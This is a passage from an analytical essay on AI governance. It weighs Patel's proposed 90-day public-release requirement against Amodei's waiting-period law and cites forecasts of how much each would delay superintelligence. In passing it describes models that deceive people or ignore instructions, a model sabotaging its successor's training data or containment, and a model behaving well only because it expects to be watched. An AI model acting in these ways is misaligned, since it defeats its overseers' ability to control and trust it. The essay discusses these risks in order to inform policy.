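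If the estimates are right, they support Patel's claim that internal use is growing quickly. But they come from an investor's leaked letter, not from Anthropic. They also don't show that the company could do without its customers, since it has to pay for the computing. Anthropic and OpenAI still released new flagship models in November 2026, so Patel's argument is mainly a forecast.

His remedy builds on a proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period.

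Patel would also require a lab to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. The lab could take as long as it needed to make the model safe before release, and could train it to refuse requests for advanced AI research. It could also keep a model private permanently, as long as it did not use that model to develop the next one.

Patel argues that a lab that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to offer a model to the public should trust them even less when using that model to build the next generation of AI. He compares keeping such a model for internal use to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. An untrustworthy model inside a lab might corrupt its successor's training data or weaken the systems meant to contain that successor, which would be more capable still.

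### Objections to the 90-day rule

The comparison with the pit bull holds only if a model is dangerous in the same way everywhere. Patel writes that the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. That is true of a model that deceives people or ignores instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, but less so of a model that obeys a malicious user. A few of the millions of people who use a public model may want to build a biological weapon, while a lab can choose and watch its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company tests whether a model follows human intentions and monitors its behavior for internal use, and also protects against large-scale misuse for public release.

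A lab could therefore have good reason to think Mythos is safe enough for its own engineers but not for anonymous customers. Under Patel's rule, the lab would have to either release the model anyway, after taking what precautions it could, or stop using it for research. Patel would probably accept this because he considers recursive self-improvement the greater danger, but someone more worried about biological weapons in the next few months might not.

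Three months of public use without an incident would also be weaker evidence than it seems that a model is safe to use inside a lab. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay convincing but doubted this part. Millions of users would find many faults that a lab's testers had missed, but few would give the model the kind of work it would do inside the lab, especially if the lab had trained the public version to refuse such work. A very capable model might also behave well in public because it predicted that people would be watching.

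A public release can help rivals catch up, too, because they can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which also argues that labs should keep the gap small, says this may be the biggest disadvantage of early release. Patel proposes letting public models refuse to help with advanced AI research, which Anthropic has begun to try. This would stop some direct help, but a competitor could still collect the model's answers to ordinary programming and mathematics questions.

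Forecasts by researchers who study the pace of AI development suggest that a waiting period alone would gain only a few months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) both estimate the effect of Amodei's version.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Source |
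|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, from a 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, from a 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, from a 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock |

The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because each new model has to wait in turn. But it doesn't add up to years, because researchers keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from forecasting models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. Patel's version would probably take longer than Amodei's, since the 90 days would start only after the lab had prepared the model for release.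 This would also give a lab in a race a reason to cut the preparation short.

Patel's rule could also conflict with the government's new role. Amodei wants officials to be able to block both public releases and internal use, through a defined process. If they blocked only a release, the rule would also stop the lab from using that model to build a successor. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June could then halt part of a company's research, even if officials only meant to keep the model from foreign users.
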